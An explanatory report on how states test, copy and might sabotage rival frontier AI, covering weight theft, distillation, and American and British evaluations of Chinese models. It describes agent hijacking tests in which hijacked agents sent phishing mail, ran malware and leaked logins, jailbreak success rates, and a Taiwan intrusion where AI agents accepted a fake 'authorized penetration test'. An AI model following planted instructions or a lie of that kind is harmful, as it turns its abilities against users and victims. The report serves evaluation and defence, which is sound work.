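# How governments test, copy and might sabotage a rival's frontier AI

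## What a rival state can learn, copy or damage in an AI system

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments increasingly see a rival country's frontier models as a strategic threat, as something worth copying, or both, so they probe them. This can range from testing a model that its maker has put online for free to breaking into the company that trained it. In December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence and protects national security systems for the United States, said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" the models, research and people of AI laboratories. The parts of the statement quoted in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) do not mention a specific country or incident.

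### The parts of an AI system

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Whoever holds the file of weights can run the model and alter it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, studied how to protect frontier models from theft and concentrated on the weights because they are the product of the data, methods and computing used in training. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of a word). To run a stolen model, a thief would need computers and the model's architecture, meaning its structure before training, though it might be possible to work this out from the weights. The file runs to terabytes, so copying it is easier to notice than copying a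 document.

Customers of a closed model never receive its weights. They send requests through an API, an interface to the model on its owner's servers, and get answers back. Because customers expect the service to be online at all hours, the owner cannot simply keep the weights offline. Some safeguards against harmful help are in the weights, because developers train models to refuse certain requests. Others are filters and monitoring that run alongside the model, so a stolen copy of the weights does not include them.

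Training offers further targets. Developers scrape much of their data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so they never fully control it, and an enemy could try to plant altered material in it. The training run is a very long calculation on many chips in data centres, which are hard to hide and depend on electricity and cooling.

A rival state can also learn methods from the staff who carry them in their heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's earlier work on model weights to cover know-how. According to the paper, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to pass on in a phone call or at a party. The 20 experts consulted for the paper rated human intelligence operations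 and lapses by staff as highly feasible routes for every class of adversary, from amateurs to the best-equipped states.

Stolen weights give a rival state a working model at once, whereas a stolen training method can improve every model the state trains afterwards, provided it has the chips, data and engineers to use the method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A state that had obtained this method before publication would have gained a lasting advantage in making its own models useful.

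### Five kinds of action

A government's least intrusive option is to download a rival's model and test it. This is possible only if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone may download its weights. The tester runs the copy on its own computers, without the developer's knowledge, and can ask it anything or retrain it to see what it does without its safeguards. In the United States, this work is done by CAISI, a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests AI models for the government. It appears as CAISSI on NIST's pages from late 2026. According to NIST's mission page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it assesses both American and adversary systems, and checks the latter for security flaws, foreign influence and backdoors (hidden ways to make a system misbehave). NIST lists assessments of three models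 by Chinese companies in 2026: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that studies the risks of advanced AI for the government.

CAISI is a technical body, but NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists tracking competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries among its focus areas as of March 2026. This gives the centre a stake in how American and Chinese models compare, though it does not make its measurements wrong. Other laboratories can at least repeat the tests when a model's weights are public.

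A rival state can query a closed model as a customer does, but it has to break in to inspect the model itself. An outsider sees only what the API returns, and the owner can log the questions, refuse the account or change the model between tests. A developer may give its own government more access, and CAISI's remit includes voluntary agreements of that sort, but a rival state cannot expect the same access.

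A rival can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it questions. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model on them. The developer needs accounts, usually many of them, and gets an imitation rather than the original weights. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models in this way since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop reports that, according to the agencies, the companies spread millions of requests across different accounts and platforms.

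A state can also use a rival's model for its own tasks, though it learns little about the model by doing so. It needs access to the service and a way round the safeguards, either a jailbreak (an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent) or a plausible lie. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes an intrusion in Taiwan in July 2026 in which hackers told an AI model that it was taking part in an "authorized penetration test", a legitimate security exercise. Up to eight AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, mapped 21 government systems over four days, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. These details come from the Israeli security firm Dream. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion by AI agents but named no culprit. Dream could not determine which model the hackers used, so the case shows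 how such a lie can be used but does not prove that anyone misused a rival's service. The choice of model matters to hackers because a company that hosts its own model can read suspicious requests and close the account, but it cannot monitor a downloaded copy.

To steal a model's weights, an intruder must reach the servers that store them or recruit someone who can. RAND grades a developer's defences against this using five security levels. A successful thief has the model itself, free of the owner's monitoring, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. The owner may not notice the theft, partly because it still has its own copy, and it cannot recall the stolen one.

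Sabotage can delay a rival's AI project or make it fail, but it gives the saboteur neither knowledge nor a copy of the model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes several options as part of a proposal to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to disable them, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). An insider could tamper with weights, training data or chip factories. Hackers could covertly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly, or more openly attack a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant. A further escalation would be a physical strike on the data centre. Degrading a training run unnoticed requires deep access to the developer's network, while a missile strike requires only the target's location. The paper describes these as things states could do and does not report that any state has done them to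 an AI laboratory.

### Why espionage can look like attack

Espionage collects information and leaves the target working, while an attack alters, degrades or destroys something. In computer security terms, espionage breaches confidentiality, and an attack harms integrity (whether programs and data are what they should be) or availability (whether they can be used). Stealing a model's weights is therefore espionage, however much the owner loses. Lee applies the same test to China's hacking of Taiwan, which he calls espionage on an industrial scale even if the hackers disable nothing.

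The distinction between spying and sabotage is clear in principle but hard to apply to an intruder who is still inside. Spies and saboteurs both begin by finding a weakness, acquiring passwords, learning how the network fits together and installing software that lets them return, sometimes for years. A saboteur has to do all this before causing any targeted damage. Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of security technology, writes in *Roundtable 10-6* (2018) by Nye, Kollars and colleagues that the difference between an offensive and a defensive intrusion lies largely in the intruder's intention. Server logs don't record intentions, but they can show how much access an intruder has, and one who has reached only the staff's email is less alarming than one who can change training code. However, an intruder with an administrator's password can usually both read and change files, and may later be ordered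 to do either.

AI training makes it even harder to tell spying from sabotage. Training runs vary, and their results are difficult to predict even without faults, which Hendrycks and colleagues say would help a saboteur avoid detection. For the same reason, a laboratory that has found a spy in its network may wrongly blame the spy if its next model turns out badly, because it has no easy way of showing that the fault was its own. Their ladder of escalating measures puts stealing weights on the same rung as covert attacks on training runs, one step above spying on a developer's messages and devices. A government targeted by these measures might rank them the same way.

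### The cybersecurity dilemma

International relations scholars have studied the general form of this problem since the 1950s as the security dilemma. One state acts to protect itself, another sees this as a threat and responds, and both end up less safe although neither wanted a conflict. Buchanan (2017) applied the idea to hacking in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*. He argues that states sometimes break into each other's important networks to assure their own security, and in doing so threaten the other side's security, "often unintentionally".

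Buchanan argues that a state that may one day want to disrupt a rival's network has to enter it long beforehand, because the preparation is slow. A state that only wants to defend itself also has reason to enter, because the best warning of an intrusion comes from the intruder's own computers. In either case, he argues, the state that discovers the intrusion has reason to fear it. He illustrates the defensive motive with documents that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked. The NSA's defenders asked the agency's own hackers for help against a group of Chinese hackers. The NSA hackers broke into five computers the group worked from and obtained its source code, its new tools and information on its future targets, which improved American defences. In an interview with Sebenius (2017), Buchanan wondered what the Chinese would have made of the operation if they had discovered it.

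The same reasoning applies to an AI laboratory. Suppose an intelligence agency in country A fears that a laboratory in country B is close to a large advance. The agency sends hackers to estimate the laboratory's progress, with orders to touch nothing. They steal an administrator's password, read test results and staff messages, and install hidden software so that they can return each month. Half a year later, an engineer at the laboratory finds the software. The engineer doesn't know about the hackers' orders, and can see that the stolen password also opens the servers on which the next model is training. B's government has to decide what the intruders intended, and if it is too trusting it may lose the model. So it cuts the laboratory off from outside networks and sends its own hackers into A's agency to find out what the intruders were after. Nobody has damaged anything yet, but A has lost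 its view of the laboratory and sees B breaking into government computers, which is roughly what A would expect if its original fear were correct.

The example is simpler than a real case would be because it assumes that B knows who broke in. Establishing that, which specialists call attribution, includes working out whom the hackers were acting for. Lee describes a Chinese contractor group whose scanning platform the US Justice Department seized in August 2026. The group worked for a company in Nanjing whose clients included the People's Liberation Army and the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service. Nina Kollars, another of the book's reviewers, thinks this kind of distance between a state and the hackers could restrain escalation, since a government may hesitate to punish a rival state if it is unsure whether that state ordered the intrusion.

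Scholars disagree about whether such a spiral would end in open conflict. The political scientist Jon Lindsay, also writing in the roundtable, accepts that states have strong reasons to hack one another but doubts that the hacking has major consequences. States hit by serious intrusions had mostly done nothing, imposed sanctions or responded in secret. Lindsay also argues that a failed attack exposes its methods and ends the intelligence collection that depended on them, so an agency with a good view of its rival will usually prefer to keep watching. Slayton objects to the definition because states break into networks for many purposes besides their own cybersecurity. The United States and Israel, for example, broke into the networks of Iran's nuclear plants to stop Iran from building a bomb.

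Buchanan replied that the dilemma arises from perceptions, and that officials have misread intrusions before. In 1998 senior Americans feared that a series of break-ins to military computers was the prelude to a crippling attack by Saddam Hussein's hackers, but the culprits were three teenagers and a twenty-year-old. When Russian spies copied files from unclassified American networks in the late 1990s, the deputy secretary of defense told Congress that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war". Neither episode led to fighting, which is Lindsay's point. But Lindsay's argument from self-interest depends on the value of future access, and that value falls if an agency believes a laboratory is months from a decisive lead, because the agency would then have little left to watch for and more reason to act.

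### A lopsided public record

Intelligence services seldom disclose their operations, so most of what outsiders know comes from victims, their governments, or leaks. Buchanan could describe the NSA's intrusion only because of Snowden's leaks. For other states' operations, he relied heavily on reports by security companies, which, as Slayton points out, have a commercial interest in raising alarm. Buchanan answers that competing firms often reach the same findings and that some of the researchers have nothing to sell. RAND included a few advanced attack methods in its study on the word of several experts, without public evidence that any state had used them.

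Even an agency's dealings with companies in its own country become public only in part. On 6 December 2026, VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported on private efforts by the NSA after AI systems had made discoveries that threatened encryption. Two days later the agency denied that it was slowing anything down and said it was helping the laboratories defend themselves. Lotz, reporting the denial, noted the underlying concern that China could steal the laboratories' work and use it to break codes. American agencies and companies publish accusations against China far more readily than the NSA discloses its own intrusions, so a lack of public reports about an operation is weak evidence that none took place.

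## American and British government tests of Chinese models

Government tests of open-weight models are an exception to this secrecy, because the testers publish their methods and scores, and anyone with enough computers can run the same models. Between September 2025 and September 2026, CAISI published six assessments of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. It carried out one of them with UK AISI.

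### The first evaluation of DeepSeek

In its first assessment, published on 30 September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It ran them on 19 benchmarks, which are sets of tasks scored in a fixed way. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and other federal agencies. The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

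CAISI also ran the models as agents in a simulated environment and tried to hijack them. Agent hijacking means planting instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, so that it works for the attacker instead of its user. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the planted instructions than those running on American frontier models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malicious software, and passed on users' login details.

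CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes more fully how the centre now runs this test. The testers give the model tools for handling invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and hide an attack in one of these items. They then check whether the model carries out the attacker's task, in full or in part. CAISI tries 31 publicly known attacks on a practice set to find which works best against each model, then measures that attack's success on new cases. It also uses an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to a particular model, as a determined attacker might.

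The figure of 12 is a ratio, so it does not show how often hijackings will happen. Suppose a company's agent reads ten emails a month that contain planted instructions. If an agent running on an American model follows 1% of such instructions, the company can expect 0.1 hijackings a month, against 1.2 with R1-0528. If the American rate is 8%, the numbers are 0.8 and 9.6. The company might tolerate 1.2 hijackings a month but not 9.6. An agent that reads only documents by the company's own staff may never encounter a planted instruction, and the harm from a hijacking depends on what the agent has permission to do. The ratio does show that R1-0528 was a much worse choice for an agent that reads messages from strangers, at least against the attacks CAISI tried.

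CAISI reported the actual rates for jailbreaks. When it sent the models overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American reference models. This is also a ratio of about 12, but the rates show that R1-0528's training to refuse had almost no effect against the technique.

The last kind of test measures how closely a model's answers follow Chinese state narratives. Testers ask about subjects on which the Chinese Communist Party has a position, and count how many of the party's talking points the answers match. By CAISI's count, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading narratives as the American models did. In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions. The model's answers matched about 26% of the talking points in Chinese,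 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic, so a company that tested it only in English would have missed most of the matches.

### Turning many tests into one number

Kimi K2 Thinking's results show why a single benchmark is a poor guide to a model's ability. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Both models scored 40.0 on Cybench, a cyber benchmark, but on CVE-Bench, another cyber benchmark, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5 to DeepSeek V3.1's 36.7. Kimi K2 Thinking also beat GPT-5 on one set of mathematics problems, by 93.1 to 91.8, but scored far below it on Cybench.

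To get an overall figure, CAISI's later assessments use item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. When students answer many exam questions, the method estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. If model *i* has ability θᵢ and task *j* has difficulty δⱼ, the probability that the model solves the task is

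pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the models' results, then puts the abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points, give or take 28, when CAISI evaluated it in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A difference of 460 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, and about 61% of the time on a harder task that V4 Pro solves one time in ten.

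CAISI also estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, because it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released some eight months earlier. This is not a forecast of how long DeepSeek would need to catch up. The comparison covers only publicly released models, so the gap to the best models inside American companies could be larger.

The eight-month lag is also an average over very uneven results. V4 Pro equalled GPT-5.5 on one set of competition mathematics problems, at 96%, and came fairly close on graduate-level science questions, with 90% against 96%. But it scored 44% against 78% on PortBench, a test of rewriting programs in another programming language, and 46% against 79% on a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. CAISI weighted five domains equally, and a different weighting would change the lag. The formula also gives each task one difficulty for all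 models, so it cannot represent a model that is unusually good at mathematics and unusually poor at programming.

DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with American models that were only two months old. CAISI found a larger gap partly because it used benchmarks that are not public. If a benchmark's questions are online, a developer may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and its model's score will then overstate the model's ability. CAISI also says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. However, an outsider who doubts the result cannot run PortBench, one of the private tests.

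### GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The results for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, were less one-sided than those for DeepSeek's models. CAISI found that none of the public hijacking attacks worked on it. The automated system needed more attempts to hijack it than to hijack other open-weight models, but fewer than for closed American ones. The second result is weaker evidence because it came from five runs with one attacker's task and one type of planted material.

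GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But when CAISI asked it to build working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) without stating a malicious purpose, it refused none of the ten tasks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

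*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and whether its safeguards got in the way, which they did not. UK AISI and CAISI published the joint evaluation on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model and four days before the company planned to release the weights. They ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted.

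In one of these tests, ExploitBench, a model receives a known flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, along with the fix, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 flaws, whereas the strongest models did so on an average of 20. CAISI's own report two weeks earlier gave GLM-5.2 about 21% on the same benchmark, so a difference of a few points between two reports may come from the set-up rather than the models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness.

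The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. A real company might be harder to attack than the simulated one, which has no defenders, does not penalise the attacker for setting off alarms and contains a deliberate path through the network. On the other hand, the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt may have cut short models that reason at length.

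UK AISI also compared open-weight and closed models on its own. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 short cyber tasks, from beginner to expert level, and on the same simulated network. It puts GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. As the table shows, the lag depends on the test as well as the model.

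| Chinese model | Evaluator and test | American model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five domains combined | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, simulated network | below Sonnet 4.5 | over 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all domains combined | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
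| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber tasks combined | Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. On 17 September CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Irregular, a private security firm, came to a similar view. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of the firm's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly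 available model.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose both the techniques and the comparison, but others can check the GLM-5.3 result because the model's weights are public.

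### How fair are the comparisons?

In the 2025 announcement, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." This is true of the best American models, which were closed, but much less true of gpt-oss, the American model in the group whose weights anyone could download. In the table CAISI published with its Kimi K2 Thinking results, DeepSeek V3.1 beats gpt-oss on six of eight benchmarks and loses on the two cyber ones. A company that wants to run a model on its own computers cannot choose GPT-5, so it would compare DeepSeek with gpt-oss.

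Price comparisons depend even more on which American model is used. In 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, based on one American model that did similar work for 35% less on average. Seven months later CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that met its criteria for price and ability, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. UK AISI compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, a larger and more expensive American model. On short cyber tasks that both models always solved, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

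Where a model runs can also affect its test results. For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI downloaded the Chinese models' weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, but it reached the American models through their APIs. In the safeguard tests, the American models therefore had the filters that their developers add for the public, while the Chinese models had only the refusals trained into their weights. The results fairly represent what a company gets when it hosts GLM-5.2 itself without adding filters, but they may not represent Z.ai's own service, which could have filters too. CAISI notes that tests through the Chinese companies' APIs might give different results. Running its own copies did, however, keep the Chinese developers from interfering with the tests.

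In the capability tests, CAISI switched off the American models' extra filters to see the most they could do. It could not switch off any filters at Z.ai, but the copy it downloaded has none. The greater risk is that the testers got less out of unfamiliar models than their developers would. To reduce this risk, CAISI used the developers' recommended settings and checked that it could reproduce some of their published scores. UK AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

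Some practitioners think the official estimate of the lag is too large. A security researcher reports in *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* that GLM-5.1 outperformed Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at finding and exploiting flaws that the researcher's team had discovered in real systems, including one at a large American bank. On CAISI and UK AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.1's successor, GLM-5.2, only matched Opus 4.6. The researcher's test is private, so outsiders can't check it any better than they can check PortBench, and one set of flaws is a narrow basis for ranking two models. Still, the flaws came from real systems, whereas the governments' simulated networks lack defenders.

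CAISI's mandate is the other reason for doubt. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the centre to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results, and Lutnick presented the first results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Lutnick's Commerce Department oversees CAISI and has a stake in the success of American technology. But CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese models, such as V4 Pro's lower cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. UK AISI, which does not answer to Lutnick, got similar results for GLM-5.2 on its short cyber tasks. Britain is a close American ally and shares some methods with CAISI, so this check is useful but not fully independent.

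The mandate probably influences what CAISI measures more than it influences the scores. The state narrative test is the clearest example. Someone has to decide which of the Chinese Communist Party's claims are misleading and whether an answer repeats them, which takes more judgement than checking whether a program runs. The test also counts only the party's claims, so it cannot show whether American models favour an American official line. The result for Kimi K2 Thinking may still be right, and bias in the test would not easily explain the difference between the model's Chinese and English answers.

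### Using the tests to restrict Chinese models

*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an article on the American law and national security website Just Security by an author who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, argues that the US government should test Chinese models faster and use the results to restrict them. The author recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. This is one official's account, though it fits the public dates. CAISI first published results for R1 in September 2025, eight months after the model's release, and by then DeepSeek had released two newer models.

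The author opposes an immediate ban. The government cannot recall weights already downloaded, and a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. The author instead wants CAISI to test new models within days, and thinks it could do so regularly on $60 million a year. NIST would then work with American developers on standards for jailbreaks, hijacking, hidden backdoors and political alignment. The standards would be voluntary at first, but cloud companies and government buyers could require them. The Commerce Department could then use the test results to decide which Chinese models American firms may host.

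CAISI's reports support part of the case. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2, it published no results on cyber capabilities, hijacking or safeguards, so buyers would have known very little about them without outside tests. The security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. An ordinary programming benchmark would not reveal this.

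Other claims in the article go further than the evidence. The author writes that CAISI has found party alignment increasing with every new Chinese model, in several languages. But Kimi K2 Thinking was about as aligned as the older R1-0528 in Chinese, and less aligned in English, Spanish and Arabic. The author also expects no Chinese model to come close to meeting the standards, although GLM-5.2 did fairly well on two of the proposed measures, hijacking and jailbreaks.

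Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, objects to treating these models as a threat, and told Axios that "open-source models that are excellent should be used." Nvidia has a commercial interest in their use because it sells the chips that run them. The author replies that people will use the models, and that the government should find out what is in them before they become hard to remove. Both agree that the models are useful, but they differ mainly on whether the risks justify limits on who may offer them.

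A common standard would also be difficult to apply to American open-weight models. CAISI points out that users who host a model themselves can remove its refusals, however well it resists jailbreaks. A standard requiring safeguards that users could not remove would exclude both gpt-oss and GLM-5.2, but testing only jailbreaks would reveal little about what a determined user could do with either model. The author wants the same standards for American and foreign models, and regular joint tests with allies so that China would find it harder to dismiss restrictions as protectionism. But in the same article, the author urges the United States to "go on offense" against Chinese developers with tighter chip controls and sanctions, which would make the tests harder to present as neutral.

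### What a government gains from testing

The most direct benefit of these tests is that they warn defenders. UK AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare, because the owners of closed models can give defenders early access to a dangerous ability until an open-weight model has it too. In its study of GLM-5.2, UK AISI cautioned that the lag it had measured did not predict how soon open models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a large advance from April 2026. By September, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 had a similar kind of ability to build complete exploits without human help. If they are right, defenders had less than five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

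Tests also help governments decide what to buy. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI helps the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, evaluate AI systems before agencies use them. Comparing bare model weights with complete American products can mislead a buyer, because an agency could add its own filters to a model it hosts. Hijacking results are more useful, provided the tests resemble the work the agency's AI agents will do.

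A government that tests a rival's model also learns how to attack it. CAISI's automated system produces hijacking attacks tailored to particular models, and the centre keeps its hijacking benchmark private. If a Chinese ministry used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to sort its email, an American intelligence service with a working attack might be able to make the agent forward messages or delete files. CAISI measures attacks in order to warn users, and its reports describe no such use. But finding a weakness takes the same work whether the tester plans to report it or exploit it, and a tester who planned to exploit it would have a reason not to publish it. Z.ai could fix the flaw in its next model but could not update the copies that others had already downloaded. Chinese testers could learn the same things about American open-weight models such as gpt-oss.

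## Copying American models through paid access

The American companies with the strongest models do not release the weights, so a Chinese developer cannot download them as CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2. It can still pay to use the models and train its own model on their answers. During 2026 Anthropic, the White House and three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. Most specialists accept that the copying happens but disagree about how much of China's AI progress it explains.

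### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains its own model, the student, to imitate a stronger model, the teacher. The developer chooses prompts in the areas where it wants the student to improve, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. If possible, it also saves the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. It then filters the results, for example by running the teacher's code or checking its mathematics against known solutions, and trains the student to reproduce what is left.

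Chinese researchers have described such projects openly. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.

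A student can learn from the teacher's text alone or from the probabilities behind it. Suppose the teacher answers a prompt with the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. Let pₜ(v) be the probability that the teacher gives to token v at position t, and qₜ(v) the student's probability for the same token, both given the prompt and the tokens so far. A developer that has only the text adjusts the student to minimise

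L(text) = − Σₜ log qₜ(yₜ),

which is small when the student gives a high probability to each token the teacher wrote. A developer that also has the teacher's probabilities can minimise

L(probabilities) = Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log [pₜ(v) / qₜ(v)],

which is zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's at every position.

Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher gives "so" a probability of 70%, "hence" 20% and "but" 10%. A student trained only on the text sees just one of these words, so it needs more examples to approach those probabilities than a student that is shown them directly.

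Someone copying a model through an API can normally learn only from its text. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open American models, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that APIs do not return the information needed to match the model's probabilities. OpenAI is a partial exception. According to *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026), it is the only laboratory that still returns token probabilities for its newest models, and it does so with their reasoning switched off. A copier who wants the reasoning therefore still has to learn it from text.

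Training on a model's reasoning as well as its answers produces a better copy, at least in mathematics. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) trained a small Qwen model on a mid-sized Qwen model's responses to 10,000 prompts. The smaller model then solved 67.8% of the problems in a mathematics test. When Jiang removed the reasoning from the responses and left only the final answers, the score fell to 31.4%, though the model's programming did not suffer. American companies now hide or summarise their models' reasoning, and many of the tricks they complain about are ways to extract it.

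### The accusations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges (requests and their answers) with its Claude models. Two months later Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the memo accused actors based mostly in China of using proxy accounts to avoid detection and of using jailbreaks to extract proprietary information.

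On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It says DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai targeted versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and it identifies the Chinese models that some of these were used to train. For example, it says MiniMax used Claude and Gemini to improve the reasoning and programming of its M2 model.

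Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies need intermediaries. The agencies describe a grey market of "transfer stations", proxy services that pass a customer's requests to an American model and disguise where they came from. They also say the companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers.

*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a market that sells Chinese customers access to American models. Suppliers provide foreign phone numbers, payment services and fake identity documents. If that is not enough, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit people to pass the identity checks in person. Customers can pay 70% to 90% less than the official price, partly because the resellers, known as transfer stations, collect free sign-up credits and sell records of their customers' exchanges to model developers.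 Most of the market is unrelated to copying, and its customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists.

The agencies judge that the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a weaker claim than saying the government ordered or paid for the copying, and the agencies give no evidence for it in that part of the advisory.

Two days after the advisory, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, including SenseTime and Xiaomi, which the agencies had not named. The table compares the paper's counts with those from February.

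| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
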